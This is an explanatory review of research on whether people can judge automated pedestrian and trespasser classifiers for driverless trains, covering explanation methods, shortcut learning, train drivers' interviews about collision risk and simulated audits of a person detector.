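# Can people judge the explanations of automated risk classifiers? Evidence from pedestrian and trespasser detection

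## What a person overseeing a risk classifier has to judge

A risk classifier is software that sorts scenes into safety-related categories, such as "person" or "no person", "dangerous" or "not dangerous". The scene usually comes from a camera, and the software has learned its categories from many images that people labelled. Railways want such classifiers mainly for driverless trains. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) describes watching the danger zone ahead as one of the train driver's main tasks and the biggest obstacle to running trains without a driver. Driverless metros such as Nuremberg's manage without person detection because their trains run in tunnels and other closed-off stretches, whereas an ordinary main line has level crossings and miles of unfenced track.

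On the railways this is still mostly preparation. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, write as engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom that the industry applies AI only where safety does not depend on it. They put the usual accuracy of AI models at 80 to 99%, while the strictest railway safety level allows a function less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. (The two figures are in different units, but no conversion would close that gap.)

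Someone has to oversee a classifier once it is in use, and European law requires this for high-risk uses. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when its risks make that necessary. They measure its success by the harm it prevents. They also point out that an overseer can intervene only with enough understanding to notice that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. An overseer's understanding is harder to check from outside than their control.

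### From the camera image to the brake

In an invented example image, a man in a dark jacket is walking beside a railway track, less than a metre from the nearer rail and turned towards it. A brick signal box stands behind him.

A person detector processes the image first, and it only marks where the man is. It would mark a man asleep on a bench a hundred metres away in the same way. A danger classifier then has to decide whether the situation is dangerous, which depends on how close the person is, which way they are heading and what they are doing. Software that can do this is much less mature than person detection. *Beyond object identification* (Müller and Schmidt, 2024) found that train drivers do much more than identify objects when they judge the risk of a collision.

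If the output is "dangerous", the train brakes when the camera is on the locomotive, or an alarm goes off in a control room when the camera is on a mast beside the line. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, notes that braking decisions will be based on sequences of images, so a detector that misses a person in a single frame may do no harm. A miss, where the detector fails to find the person in the whole sequence, can lead to a collision, and collisions between trains and people are typically fatal. A false alarm, such as when the detector mistakes a safety vest on a hook for a person, causes an unnecessary stop and some delay.

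An overseer can intervene in this chain at different times. An auditor works before approval or between software versions, has time and many images to examine, and can refuse approval or send the classifier back for retraining. An operator works while the system is running, gets one case at a time, and can confirm an alarm, dismiss it or overrule the brake. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction for systems in use, between real-time oversight of single outputs and systemic oversight, in which somebody follows the system's behaviour over many cases and has it retrained or redesigned. In their hospital examples, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, and a system designer watches for a slow decline in the model's performance.

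People auditing a detector have far more time to judge it than people overseeing it while a train is running. In the first of Müller's simulated audits of a person detector, participants spent between 45 minutes and two and a half hours on 48 sequences of ten images. A train at 100 kilometres an hour covers almost 28 metres every second.

### A right decision for a wrong reason

Anyone who looks at the man by the signal box will agree that "dangerous" is the right output. The person overseeing the classifier also has to judge whether it gave that output for the right reason, and whether it will work in other places or other weather.

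People who have labelled test images can answer the first question by counting, without explanations. The research project safe.trAIn (2025) set a target that can be checked this way for driverless regional trains. The system should be as good as a driver overall, which the project translated into a failure rate of 1% when there is something to detect. The failure rate is 1 minus recall, the share of all obstacles present that the system detects, so the system may miss ten of 1,000 obstacles in the test data. Danger is harder to count than people, because somebody first has to decide which images are dangerous, and experienced train drivers differ a good deal on that, as Müller (2025) notes in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*.

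As a simple example of a wrong reason, the same paper describes a danger classifier that infers danger from the mere presence of a person. It would classify the man by the signal box correctly, but it would also stop the train for passengers waiting well back on a platform.

A less obvious case is the *shortcut*, an irrelevant feature that the classifier uses instead of the relevant ones because it occurred together with them in the training data. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) gives the example of a dataset in which all the dangerous images come from one location. Suppose this location is the stretch with the signal box. During training, the signal box then predicts the label "dangerous" just as well as a person's distance to the track does, so the data give the classifier no reason to use the distance instead.

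Person detectors can pick up shortcuts too. Tagiew and colleagues agreed with the amateur actors in their railway images to leave the actors' faces unblurred, although data protection would normally call for blurring. If they had blurred the faces, every image with a person in it would also have contained a blurred patch, and a detector could have learned to find the blur instead of the person.

*Overfitting* is a different fault, in which the classifier has learned its training examples too exactly and uses irrelevant details as well as the relevant features. An overfitted danger classifier might respond to the man's distance and direction, but only when he is in front of the brick wall that stood behind the people in its training images. If the same man stands in front of a hedge, it may not report danger.

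Four imaginary classifiers, each reduced to a single rule, show why one image cannot separate these cases:

| What the classifier relies on | Man close to the track, by the signal box | Same man, just as close, at another place | Man far from the track, by the signal box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and direction | dangerous (right) | dangerous (right) | not dangerous (right) |
| Presence of any person | dangerous (right) | dangerous (right) | dangerous (false alarm) |
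| Signal box (shortcut) | dangerous (right) | not dangerous (miss) | dangerous (false alarm) |
| Distance, direction and signal box (overfitting) | dangerous (right) | not dangerous (miss) | not dangerous (right) |

Real classifiers weigh many features by degrees and would not fit so neatly into one row. The first column is the same in every row, and an operator with one alarm on the screen can see only that column. An auditor can check the other columns if the test images cover them. If the test images come from the same stretch of line as the training images, the classifier with the shortcut can meet a 1% target and still fail on the next stretch.

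A classifier whose reasons are right may still not work elsewhere. None of the images that Tagiew and colleagues published were taken at night, and the train always moved away from the actors, for their safety. A classifier trained only on these images could rely on the right features by day and still fail after dark, because it no longer detects the person whose distance it should use. So an auditor who is satisfied with the classifier's reasons still has to check what is missing from its training images.

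### What explanations add

Developers attach explanations to a classifier so that an overseer can understand why it classifies cases as it does. These explanations come in several forms, and some show much more than others.

A *highlight* is a mark over the part of an image where the system reports a detection. In Müller's simulated audits, it was a transparent red ellipse over each detected person. A highlight shows the overseer what the system detected but almost nothing about why.

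A *heat map*, also called a saliency map, colours each area of the image by how much it contributed to the decision. If the signal box is red and the man is not, the auditor has reason to worry. A heat map shows which areas mattered but not what the classifier picked up there. Red over the man could reflect his distance to the track, his posture or his jacket.

*Concept images* are meant to fill that gap. They are other images from the dataset that activate the classifier in a similar way to the image in question. If they all show people close to a track, in many different places, that is evidence in the classifier's favour. If the people are at all sorts of distances but the same signal box appears every time, the classifier may be relying on a shortcut. The overseer has to notice this repetition and conclude that it is a bad sign.

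Explanations can also come in words, which are quick to read, for example "person close to the track and turned towards it". This sentence also describes the scene well, so it sounds convincing whether or not the classifier used those features.

None of these explanations shows directly how the classifier works. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues stress that explanations computed after training represent the model's reasoning and can misrepresent it. They consider a model simple enough for engineers to read directly, such as a decision tree, the only safe option for now. That is little help here, because railway research on finding people in camera images concentrates on deep neural networks, which nobody can read that way. When an overseer objects to a strange explanation, the fault may therefore lie in the classifier or only in the explanation.

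XRAISE (Explainable AI for Railway Safety Evaluations) examines whether people can use such material in a safety assessment. The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, part of the Federal Railway Authority, funded the project for 2024 to 2026. TU Dresden's announcement, *New project* (2023), presents it as a response to a problem that safety assessors face. Something unexpected in the camera image may be a shadow or a child playing on the tracks, and the assessor has to be sure that the system is not overconfident about which it is, even though the technology may make it impossible in principle to provide the relevant evidence. Explanations might supply some of what is missing. This is the grantee's account of the purpose, and the funder may have had additional reasons.

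The project has produced a good part of the research on railway classifiers and their overseers. This includes the study of train drivers by Müller and Schmidt, the experiment by Müller and Klausing, and a review of 68 user studies of heat maps, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (Müller, 2024). The project also supported the image collection of Tagiew and colleagues. If a final report exists, it had not circulated widely by early October 2026. The evidence is narrow because one group at one university ran most of the railway experiments, mainly with lay participants and with simulated classifiers whose outputs the researchers had made by hand. Müller and Klausing expect that railway or AI experts might respond differently.

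### Measuring whether an overseer can tell the difference

A researcher can test whether explanations help by showing an overseer a mix of explanations from flawed and sound classifiers and recording which ones the overseer objects to. The researcher should also count objections to the sound classifiers' explanations, because an overseer who objects to everything would catch every flawed classifier.

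Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates a person's *sensitivity* from their *criterion*. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the person tells flawed cases from sound ones. The criterion is how much evidence they want before objecting. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs, and it fits the auditor's task just as well.

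Suppose two overseers review the same 200 explanations, 40 from a flawed classifier and 160 from a sound one. Here, a "false alarm" is an overseer's mistake of objecting to a sound explanation.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed explanations flagged, of 40 | 24 (60%) | 36 (90%) |
| Sound explanations flagged, of 160 | 48 (30%) | 120 (75%) |
| Sensitivity d′ | about 0.78 | about 0.61 |

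The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The function z converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. This gives 0.253 − (−0.524), or about 0.78, for A and 1.282 − 0.674, or about 0.61, for B. Someone who flagged flawed and sound explanations at the same rate would score 0, however many flaws they caught.

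So B catches 12 more flaws than A and is nevertheless slightly worse at telling them apart. B simply objects more readily. If A lowered the bar until 75% of the sound explanations got flagged as well, A's sensitivity would predict about 37 catches out of 40, one more than B. (With only 40 flawed cases a gap this small could easily be chance, and nobody should rank two real auditors on it.)

B may still be the better person for the job if a flaw can kill someone and a needless objection takes an hour to recheck, because A lets 16 flawed explanations through and B lets 4 through. Judging by d′, though, B's catches come more from caution than from insight into the explanations. A better explanation should raise d′, but telling people to be more suspicious may only move the criterion.

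Plain accuracy would mislead even more. A judges 136 of the 200 explanations correctly and B judges 76 correctly, but a person who never objects would judge 160 correctly. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that studies of AI assistance usually report accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, and that these figures don't show whether the system's design has shifted people's threshold. The best threshold also varies from case to case. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

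Several of the TU Dresden experiments asked participants to rate, on a slider from 0 to 100, how well the AI had done its job, instead of counting detections. In Müller's experiment with concept images, the instructions explained that a rating could reflect whether the decision was correct, how well the concept images matched the classified image, and how well the concept images matched the decision, but left participants to choose how to combine the three. A 70 might therefore mean "right decision, odd reason" from one person and "nothing much wrong anywhere" from another. Müller and Klausing also suspect that people asked about a classifier's inner workings answer an easier question instead, about which features of the scene matter for danger.

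Ratings can still serve as evidence. If people give lower ratings to classifiers that the researcher knows are flawed, they are responding to something in those classifiers. To measure hits and false alarms, the researcher has to set a score below which a rating counts as an objection, then count the flawed cases (hits) and sound cases (false alarms) that fall below it. Average ratings, such as 55 for one group of explanations and 54 for another, don't provide those counts.

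## How train drivers decide whether someone near the track is in danger

To assess a danger classifier's reasons, an overseer needs some idea of what the right reasons are. Train drivers are the obvious people to ask because they judge this kind of danger for a living. For *Beyond object identification*, Müller and Schmidt interviewed 33 drivers about photographs of possible collisions. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint; the peer-reviewed version appeared in *Cognition, Technology and Work* in September 2025.

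### The interviews

The drivers, all men, had worked in the job for 1 to 45 years, with an average of 19.6. Seventeen drove suburban and regional trains, ten drove freight trains and six drove long-distance trains. The researchers recruited them through the German train drivers' union, an online forum, the university's pool of volunteers and personal contacts. Twenty turned down the payment because the topic interested them or they wanted to support the research, so the group may be more interested in the subject than train drivers in general.

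Each driver looked at 15 still images taken from the train's point of view, in most cases during a video call. Eight showed people, four showed objects such as a fallen tree, and three showed both. For every image, the interviewer asked how dangerous the situation was on a scale from 1 to 10, why, what would make it less or more dangerous, and how ambiguous it was. The questions about changes bring out factors that a driver might otherwise take for granted. For example, a driver who says fog would make the scene more dangerous shows that visibility matters to him, even if the image was taken on a clear day.

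Müller and Schmidt chose still images because drivers watching a video would see at once which way someone was moving and might use this without mentioning it. With a photograph, drivers have to say what information is missing. But collision risk depends on the train's speed, which a photograph doesn't show, so the same image could get any rating from 1 to 10 depending on what a driver assumed. The researchers therefore used the ratings only to compare the images roughly. The average ratings range from 1.9 for several people standing behind the safety line on a platform to 8.1 for a birch lying across the track.

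Müller and Schmidt marked every statement about risk in the transcripts of the drivers' answers, including statements about how the scene could be different, and merged those that differed only in wording into one concept. This left between 237 and 574 concepts per image. They then sorted the concepts into groups that they developed from the answers. They left out what drivers would do (brake, sound the whistle) and what drivers said about their own state of mind. They acknowledge that deciding whether two statements express the same concept is partly subjective, so they counted groups rather than single concepts. The preprint reports no measure of agreement between independent coders.

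### What the drivers talked about

The drivers made 11,741 codable statements, about 24 per driver and image. People accounted for 39.8% of them, and objects and animals for 18.5%. The statements about people fall into six groups:

| What drivers said about people | Share of all statements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 9.6% | a child, a track worker, how many people there are |
| Mental state | 7.1% | cannot hear the train, may intend self-harm |
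| Location | 6.9% | close to the track, behind the safety line |
| Movement | 5.9% | walking towards the track, running |
| Action | 5.2% | waiting for a train, playing, putting something on the rail |
| Physical features | 4.9% | wearing a safety vest, back turned to the train |

Only about a sixth of the drivers' statements about people concerned where those people were. Drivers talked at least as much about what people might be thinking or feeling, which cameras do not record. In contrast, Müller and Klausing report that lay people give distance the most weight when they rate a danger classifier.

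These shares don't rank the cues by importance. A driver may mention a location only to show which person he means, and may leave out the train's speed because it matters in every image. The shares also depend on the images. When someone was on the track, for example, movement made up 13.3% of everything the drivers said, because the danger would pass only if that person moved.

The drivers considered different mental states depending on whom they saw. They wondered what track workers knew, but hardly ever what they felt or intended, while the reverse was true for ordinary people. The safety vest seems to explain much of the difference, since the drivers also wondered what a photographer wearing one knew. They wondered most often whether someone could perceive the train when they saw a person walking between the rails or a child walking beside the track with a parent.

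Another 38% of the statements concerned the setting rather than the obstacle: the operation of the train (13.6%), the infrastructure (9.9%), the natural environment, including light and weather (7.4%), and safety measures such as fences and barriers (7.2%). Drivers used the setting to interpret the people in it. A hood may mean the wearer can't see the train coming, but a hood in bright sunshine made some drivers think of suicide. A driver who knows the timetable can tell whether a passenger train is due, and so whether someone alone on a platform is normal or worrying.

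Drivers talked about people's intentions more for a picture of an abandoned pram on the track than for any other image, even though the picture showed no people. One driver said, "Where there's a pram, there's a mother," and expected her to run back for it as his locomotive approached. Müller and Schmidt could trace connections like this one but couldn't count them, because a statement such as "the person could walk towards the track" may be a prediction or just an answer to the question of what would make things worse.

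### One position, two different risks

If a track worker is standing on the track some distance ahead, many train drivers will only sound the warning signal, but for a small child they will start braking from far away. This example comes from *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles* (Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 68 train drivers in Serbia. Of these drivers, 51 had hit a person at some point, suicides included, and 66 had narrowly missed one. They worried less about the worker because workers have the training and fitness to get out of the way in time. The German drivers said that a worker who raises a hand has seen the train and will stay clear, and that a carelessly worn vest suggests someone who may not take safety very seriously.

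The other example from Rosić and colleagues involves two cars at a level crossing. To illustrate it with invented numbers, a train travelling at 100 kilometres an hour is 600 metres from the crossing and will arrive in about 22 seconds. One car is rolling off the rails and will be clear within a few seconds. A second car is 300 metres down the road, approaching at 50 kilometres an hour, and will reach the crossing at about the same time as the train unless it stops. A classifier that relied on position would report the first car and ignore the second. Several of the drivers in Müller and Schmidt's study, judging that study's picture of a level crossing, worried instead about the approaching car and assumed that the one on the track would be gone by the time they got there.

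Trains take so long to stop that a train driver has to assess people and vehicles that are still a kilometre or two ahead, Rosić and colleagues write. The driver can't wait to see what a car does, and has to guess whether the person at the wheel has noticed the train.

Rosić and colleagues present both examples as illustrations and don't report how many of the 68 drivers reasoned this way.

### How much the drivers disagreed

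The preprint gives the average rating for each image but not the spread, and it includes no measure of agreement between drivers. It does describe how their reasons differed. Some drivers concentrated on train operation and others on the environment, and some talked mainly about what people were doing while others talked about what they might be thinking. The number of statements per image ranged from 3 to 68, and a driver's average was almost uncorrelated with his years in the job (the correlation was −0.03).

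Drivers also saw different dangers in the same detail. In one picture, an elderly person on crutches is leaving the track, and a small yellow object lies on the rail. Some drivers took the object for a brake shoe, a metal wedge that could derail the train. One took it for a railway detonator, a small explosive charge that warns drivers of trouble ahead, and inferred that a broken-down train was blocking the line.

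Some of this disagreement would probably disappear in a real cab, because drivers there know their speed, their route and whether a leaning tree has been that way for months. Two drivers who judged a photograph differently because they imagined different speeds might well agree if told the speed. So the interviews are better evidence of differences in drivers' reasons than of differences in the verdicts they would reach in a cab.

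Drivers differed even in how they interpreted the question of how ambiguous a scene was. Some rated whether they knew what was happening, others rated whether they knew how to react, and many switched between the two from one image to the next. Müller and Schmidt considered these ratings impossible to interpret. Experts are evidently as prone as lay people to reading a rating scale in their own way.

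Developers still need labels to train and test a danger classifier, so someone has to decide even the cases that the drivers left open. *CogRail* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether AI models can tell where an object is in relation to the track, whether its movement could bring it onto the track, and whether it poses no threat, a potential threat or a serious one. The second task would cover the approaching car. But experts assigned each object a single threat level, and the example given for "serious" is an obstacle on the track. On that reading, the benchmark would count the car that is just rolling off the rails as a serious threat, and a driver who disagreed as wrong. Tian and colleagues also cut many of the objects out of other photographs and pasted them into the railway scenes. These objects have no connection with their surroundings, so the inferences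 that drivers draw from a setting may not work for them.

### What an overseer can check a reason against

Drivers may interpret the same sign differently, so an auditor has no agreed list of reasons to compare a heat map with. For example, a heat map may show red over a man's hood. One driver might take a hood in the rain as a sign that the man can't see the train, another might take a hood in sunshine as a sign of something worse, and a third might not mention it. Much of what the drivers relied on also has no location in the image, so a heat map can't show it. Drivers infer that a man hasn't heard the train from his posture, his headphones and the weather, and an explanation of an image classifier can at most point to those signs. A match or mismatch between an explanation and one driver's reasons is therefore only weak evidence for or against the classifier.

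Researchers who test explanations on people decide for themselves what counts as relevant, so participants' ratings are based on a simplified world. Müller's experiment with concept images treats a person's relation to the track as the relevant feature and the person's action as a less relevant one. Müller and Klausing count distance, direction and action as relevant. Experiments need some simplification, but these leave out who the person is, which the drivers mentioned more than anything else about people.

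The drivers' reasons are an unproven standard. Accident research supports some of their cues, such as alcohol and how people behave just before a collision, but for most of their inferences about mental states, it is an open question whether they predict collisions. Some drivers took dirty or ill-fitting clothes as a sign that a person might be drunk, and an auditor could reasonably object to a classifier that did the same. The drivers also judged the risk in a photograph without seeing a classifier's decision or an explanation of one, so the interviews did not test them as overseers.

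Experts disagree about which features are relevant, and even incidental scenery, which may seem the easiest to rule out, can help predict danger. Müller and Klausing say that the surroundings are an important predictor on a working railway. In the interviews, drivers expected trespassers where a fence was missing, and one expected people to cross the line in summer because he knew of a lake nearby. Müller and Klausing had good reason to treat the background as irrelevant in their experiment, because all their images came from one railway test site, where the backgrounds differed only superficially.

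On a real line, red over the background of a heat map could mean that the classifier has learned to detect missing fences, or that it relies on a shortcut such as the signal box. Sometimes the same feature is both a sensible cue and an accident of the data. Drivers considered the type of line when they judged risk, but Müller and Schmidt point out that researchers often take their obstacle pictures on branch lines, because it is a problem to put obstacles on a busy main line. A classifier could learn from such pictures to associate danger with branch lines. The driver who mentioned the lake could explain why it mattered, and his explanation implies that it matters much less in January. A heat map might show that the classifier used the lake, but not whether it would disregard the lake in winter.

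An overseer can still reject some reasons as wrong without having a list of the right ones. If a man stands equally close to the track in two places, with the same view of the train and the same ways onto the line, the colour of the wall behind him should make no difference, and probably no driver would disagree. Testing a reason this way requires images that differ only in the suspect feature, and enough knowledge of railways to tell whether two places are equivalent. Drivers said that dense foliage at a level crossing can keep people from seeing the train, so replacing a brick signal box with a hedge could affect the danger even though it may look like a harmless change of scenery.

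## Judging a person detector from the people it highlights

A person detector should be easier to judge than a danger classifier, because people can see whether a red mark covers a person without knowing what a hood or a missing fence means to a train driver. Müller used this simple case to study how people grade a detector when they can see its mistakes. In her three experiments, all simulated audits, the grades depended on more than how well the detector had found people.

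### The simulated audit

Each experiment had 33 new participants, 99 in all, from TU Dresden's pool of volunteers. They were 18 to 74 years old, with an average age of about 28, and Müller describes them as laypeople. Each participant worked through 48 sequences of ten still images. Every image showed one to fifteen people near a railway track.

The 50 image sequences, two of them for practice, came from two public collections. Of these, 41 came from RailGoerl24, which Tagiew and colleagues recorded in one day in April 2024 at a railway test centre in Görlitz. Amateur actors, from children to elderly people, crossed the tracks, lay down on them and walked in groups, and one actor wore a kangaroo costume. RailGoerl24 has 12,205 images with 33,556 boxes around people.

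The other nine sequences came from *OSDaR23* (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023), a collection that the German rail infrastructure company DB Netz recorded from a track vehicle in Hamburg in September 2021. The collection contains 45 short sequences with 204,091 annotations. The nine used in the experiments show ordinary passengers waiting or walking at stations.

Müller made the highlights by hand so that she could decide who went undetected and in which images. She grouped the sequences in threes by theme, for example three people lying on the track as the train approaches. (The locomotive in Görlitz only moved away from the actors, so she presumably put those images in reverse order.) From each group, participants saw one sequence without mistakes and two with different kinds of mistake. Which sequence had which mistake varied between participants, so an unusually dramatic scene could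 not distort the comparison.

Participants first watched an instruction video of about two and a half minutes. It explained that the AI's only task was to detect people, that it should find everyone and not mistake objects for people, and that it could not judge risks such as whether someone might step onto the track.

They then saw the ten images of a sequence without highlights, for half a second each. Next, they saw each image beside its highlighted version and answered "How well has the AI done its job?" on a slider from 0 to 100. Finally, they watched the sequence again, rated it as a whole and typed an explanation of their rating.

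### What each kind of mistake cost

In every experiment, the detector made no mistakes in a third of the sequences. In another third, it missed people who were hard to see because they were small, low in contrast, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. The last third differed between experiments. In Experiment 1, the detector missed people in plain view. In Experiment 2, it found everyone but also highlighted an object, such as a safety vest, a poster with people on it or a piece of railway equipment. In Experiment 3, it missed someone who was hard to see and highlighted an object in the same sequence.

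The table gives the average ratings for whole sequences, with the average of the ten single-image ratings in brackets:

| Experiment | No mistakes | Misses of people who were hard to see | Last third of the sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 (95.4) | 66.2 (74.5) | obvious misses: 53.9 (69.0) |
| 2 | 95.1 (95.5) | 65.3 (76.1) | false alarms: 78.8 (84.3) |
| 3 | 95.8 (96.1) | 71.5 (78.7) | misses with false alarms: 65.1 (73.5) |

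(The text of the article gives 53.0 for obvious misses, but the difference it reports fits the 53.9 in its table. The journal's table for Experiment 2 mostly repeats the figures for Experiment 1, and the Müller preprint has the correct ones.)

In Experiment 1, ratings fell by almost 29 points when the detector missed someone who was hard to see, and by only 12 more when it missed someone in plain view. Even when the missed people were barely visible, the average rating was only about 70. These ratings are strict, but they fit the instruction that the detector should find everyone.

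The 12-point difference is harder to interpret. Participants may have assumed that the detector sees much as they do and excused it for missing people they could hardly see themselves. Müller gives two other possible reasons. People who are hard to see are often farther away, so the train may still have time to brake. They also tend to appear small at the start of a sequence and larger later, so the detector only found them late, whereas with an obvious miss it lost someone it had already found. Her sequences cannot separate these explanations.

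In Experiment 2, a false alarm lowered the rating by about 16 points, roughly half as much as a miss. In Experiment 3, adding a false alarm to a miss lowered it by only another 6. Müller compares the 6 points with a drop of 21 for a false alarm alone, but she measures that drop from 100 rather than from the rating for faultless sequences. Either figure supports her conclusion that two mistakes together lower the rating by less than the sum of their separate effects. It is therefore hard to tell from a single score what went wrong. A miss alone averaged 65.3 in Experiment 2, and a miss plus a false alarm averaged 65.1 in Experiment 3.

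Müller also concludes that people's ratings of a miss do not depend on the other mistakes they see during the audit, but her figures leave some doubt. The same misses in the same sequences scored 6.2 points higher in Experiment 3 than in Experiment 2. She had expected such a rise if context mattered, because the alternative in Experiment 3 was a detector that made two mistakes at once. The gap is about 2.3 standard errors, based on the published averages and standard deviations. This is only weak evidence, because the two experiments had different participants and other pairs of experiments could also be compared. If the effect is real, an auditor who has just reviewed a very poor detector may rate a mediocre one more generously.

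### Where the missed person was

The position of the missed person affected the ratings more than anything else that Müller varied. She distinguished people in the train's path, where a passing train would hit them, from people outside it, and grouped both by their distance from the camera. These are the average ratings when the detector missed someone who was hard to see:

| Position of the missed person | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
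|---|---|---|---|
| In the path, under 40 m away | 36.3 | 38.3 | 44.8 |
| In the path, 40 to 80 m | 56.9 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| In the path, over 80 m | 62.3 | 56.6 | 67.7 |
| Outside the path, under 40 m | 68.6 | 68.5 | 75.0 |
| Outside the path, 40 to 80 m | 76.5 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Outside the path, over 80 m | 81.9 | 80.1 | 84.9 |

In Experiment 1, the results for a missed person right in front of the train and for one far away and outside its path differed by almost 46 points. Yet all the participants had learned from the video that the system could not judge danger.

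Distance alone would be weak evidence that participants were thinking about danger, because a nearby person also looks bigger and missing them seems more foolish. Comparing people at similar distances gives stronger evidence. In Experiment 1, being in the path lowered the rating by 32 points for people under 40 metres away and by about 20 points for people farther away. The gap was also about 20 points for obvious misses.

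Position also explains most of the difference between misses and false alarms. When the missed person was outside the path and at least 40 metres away, participants rated the detector no lower than when it highlighted a safety vest. They rated it clearly lower for a miss only when the person was closer (68.5 against 77.8).

The pattern appeared in all three experiments, but all three used the same sequences. Their agreement therefore shows that new people respond to these images in the same way, though other images might give different results. Some features of the scenes also occurred together. Ratings generally rose when more people were present, presumably because missing one of six seems less serious than missing the only person there, but they fell again for groups of eight or more. Müller attributes this fall to her large groups often being in danger, for example when crossing the tracks.

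Participants also seem to have differed in how much weight they gave to position. In Experiment 1, ratings for a missed person who was close and in the path had a standard deviation of 27.9 points, compared with 13.1 for one who was far away and outside the path. Part of this spread may be because each participant rated only a few such sequences.

The written explanations reveal less about the role of danger than the ratings do. In Experiment 1, participants mentioned a miss in 63% of their explanations, the person's distance from the train in 15% and whether someone was on the tracks in 14%. They mentioned danger itself in only 7%, and some participants mentioned it much more often than others. An audit manager who read only the explanations could easily underestimate how much danger had affected the scores.

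### From finding people to preventing collisions

Participants were supposed to grade the detector on finding people, but Müller suggests that many graded it on preventing collisions. The clearest evidence comes from a few participants who wrote that they had lowered a rating because the detector highlighted people who were obviously not in danger. Several others marked it down for failing to highlight a dangerous object, such as a pram on the track. But a person detector is designed to highlight everyone, whether or not they are in danger, and to ignore objects such as an empty pram.

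The instructions may explain some of this. Participants heard in the video that the study was about how people evaluate the *safety* of AI systems, and that the AI might not have attended to all *relevant* areas. The rating question then referred to the AI's "job" without repeating what the job was. A conscientious participant could have concluded that a miss on the track should count for more, even though the detector could not locate the track. No group received narrower wording, so it is unclear how many of the 46 points it would have removed.

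### When danger should count

Weighting misses by danger is accepted practice in research on self-driving cars. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a street scene in which a detector finds five of nine objects (56% recall) and reports nothing that isn't there (100% precision). The proposed safety score is still 0, because one of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car could kill.

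*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) takes a more gradual approach, weighting each object by how close it and the car will come to each other and how soon. A detector gains this weight for finding the object and loses it for a miss. According to *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), such measures exist because recall and similar figures are not tied to any particular task, which makes them easy to compare between datasets but cannot show whether a detector is good enough for driving.

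By this standard, the fault would lie with the participants who gave the same rating for a missed passenger on a bench and a missed child on the rails. Still, the engineers write down their weights, where others can check them, and apply the same weights to every image, while the participants didn't state theirs and probably didn't all apply them in the same way.

Their weights were also crude for a railway, since they relied almost entirely on position and hardly used the drivers' richer cues, such as what someone was about to do. They were also more forgiving when a missed person in the path was farther away, which makes sense only if the train is slow. At 100 kilometres an hour, a train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared (an assumed figure) needs almost 390 metres to stop, so braking would not save a person 30 or even 90 metres ahead. In their requirements for OSDaR23, Tagiew and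 colleagues therefore call for images with objects several hundred metres away, and they cite 240 metres as the median distance at which people detect a person on the railway. The farthest distance group in Müller's analysis begins at 80 metres.

### Auditing a part against the task of the whole

The participants' weighting would cause a more serious problem in a real audit of a person detector. Tagiew and colleagues divide collision prediction into obstacle detection, distance estimation and track detection, and count an object as an obstacle only if it is in the train's path. A person detector contributes to obstacle detection. If it has no information about where the track is, it can't give priority to people on the track.

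This means that a harmless miss can indicate the risk of a fatal one. Suppose a detector often misses people who are crouching. One auditor sees images of people crouching far from the track, and another sees images of people crouching between the rails in front of the train. Going by the averages from Experiment 1, the first might rate this weakness at about 82 and the second might rate it at about 36. The first auditor might approve the detector because nobody in those images was in danger, and it could then miss the next person who crouches on the track.

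The strict auditor could also mislead the developers. A report that the detector "fails to recognise people in danger" suggests that it needs to learn about danger or tracks, when it actually needs more training images of people crouching. If the low score came instead from the part of the system that locates the track, improving the person detector would not help.

A person's position can still affect a detector that has no information about the track. A person lying on the ballast may blend into the stones but would stand out against a platform. An auditor therefore needs to test the detector on people in both places and report the results separately. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) proposes something similar for cars, with a separate recall figure for objects that pose an imminent risk of collision. If a detector finds 99% of the people in the path and 80% of those outside it (invented figures),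 an auditor who sees both numbers can ask why they differ and whether whatever causes the misses outside the path could also cause misses on the track. A single score weighted by danger would mostly hide the lower recall outside the path.

A weighted score suits the complete system better, which combines detection with the person's distance and the course of the track to decide whether to brake. If the participants had judged that system, the low ratings for people in the path would have been largely reasonable.

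Developers can decide in advance which misses count. The safe.trAIn project counts hits and misses against the definition of each safety function, so whoever writes the definition must decide whether a detector also has to find people outside the path. But *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025), a paper from the same project, reports that it can be unclear how much a particular weakness in an AI component affects the safety of the whole train. It concludes that setting thresholds takes expert judgement and recommends a team of railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists.

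The members of such a team might not agree on the grades either. Müller suspects that AI experts would pay more attention to what the detector can do, and that railway experts might focus on danger even more than her participants did. She also doubts that training would make auditors immune to such biases. Her experiments did not test these expectations because all the participants were laypeople.

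### Three missed images or ten

Participants rated a whole sequence lower than they rated its ten images on average, unless it contained no mistakes. In Experiment 1, the difference was 8 points when the detector missed people who were hard to see and 15 when the misses were obvious. If an audit had a pass mark of 70, the sequences with missed people who were hard to see would pass on average using single-image ratings (74.5) but fail using whole-sequence ratings (66.2). The same participants gave both sets of ratings, one shortly after the other.

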